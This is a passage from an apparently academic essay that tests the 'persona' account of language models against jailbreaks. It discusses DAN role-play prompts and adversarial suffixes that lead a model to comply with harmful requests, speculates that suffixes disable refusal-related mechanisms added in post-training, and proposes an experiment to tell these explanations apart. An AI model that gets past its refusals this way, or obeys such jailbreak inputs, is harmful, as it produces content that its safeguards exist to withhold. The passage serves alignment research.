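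So the persona account makes some testable predictions, at least about how training generalizes. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) also supports it, reporting that probes for emotion were as accurate on pretrained models as on instruction-tuned ones, as expected if post-training mostly reuses what pretraining built. The support is modest, because anyone who thinks that models learn most concepts in pretraining would expect the same result. Even *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum post that doubts the approach will keep superintelligent AI safe, grants that persona theory seems to be working for current models, though neither the post's assessment nor the probe result is about suffixes.

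The best reply to the objection is that the appeal to bugs limits what the account is meant to explain. Marks and colleagues say that a model can simulate the Assistant imperfectly and doesn't always stay in character, and that they are unsure how much of its behavior their account covers. An account of how a model simulates a character isn't refuted by cases where the simulation malfunctions. On this reading, the account explains DAN and other role-play prompts, while the suffixes exploit bugs that need a separate explanation.

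I think this reply works only if one can tell which inputs are outside the account's scope without first checking whether they fit it.

For mistakes like the one about 9.11, researchers can do this by testing the model's arithmetic in other ways. "Gibberish" might serve as a similar criterion for suffixes, but some suffixes are partly readable, and a string that looks like noise to a person may still carry information for a model.

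Marks and colleagues allow that post-training might add something like a content filter, which would act on the model's output without belonging to any character. They also cite studies that found a small share of internal features only in post-trained models, often related to refusal or to the chat template tokens. If refusal depends partly on such mechanisms, a suffix could disable them without changing the Assistant's character. This would explain the selective effect of the suffixes better than a drunk author does, but the persona account would then be incomplete for refusals in general, including refusals of plain requests.

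Researchers could also test the original doubt directly by showing a model a harmful request with a successful suffix, quoted in a new conversation, and asking how a typical AI assistant would reply. If the model predicts a refusal but complies when it receives the same message itself, the suffix hasn't changed its stated picture of the Assistant, and something else must explain the compliance. If it predicts compliance, but predicts a refusal when random tokens replace the suffix, then the suffix does affect that picture, and Marks and colleagues conceded too much. The suffix might disturb the prediction as well as the reply, so the researchers would need to check that the model still answers other questions about the quoted message correctly.
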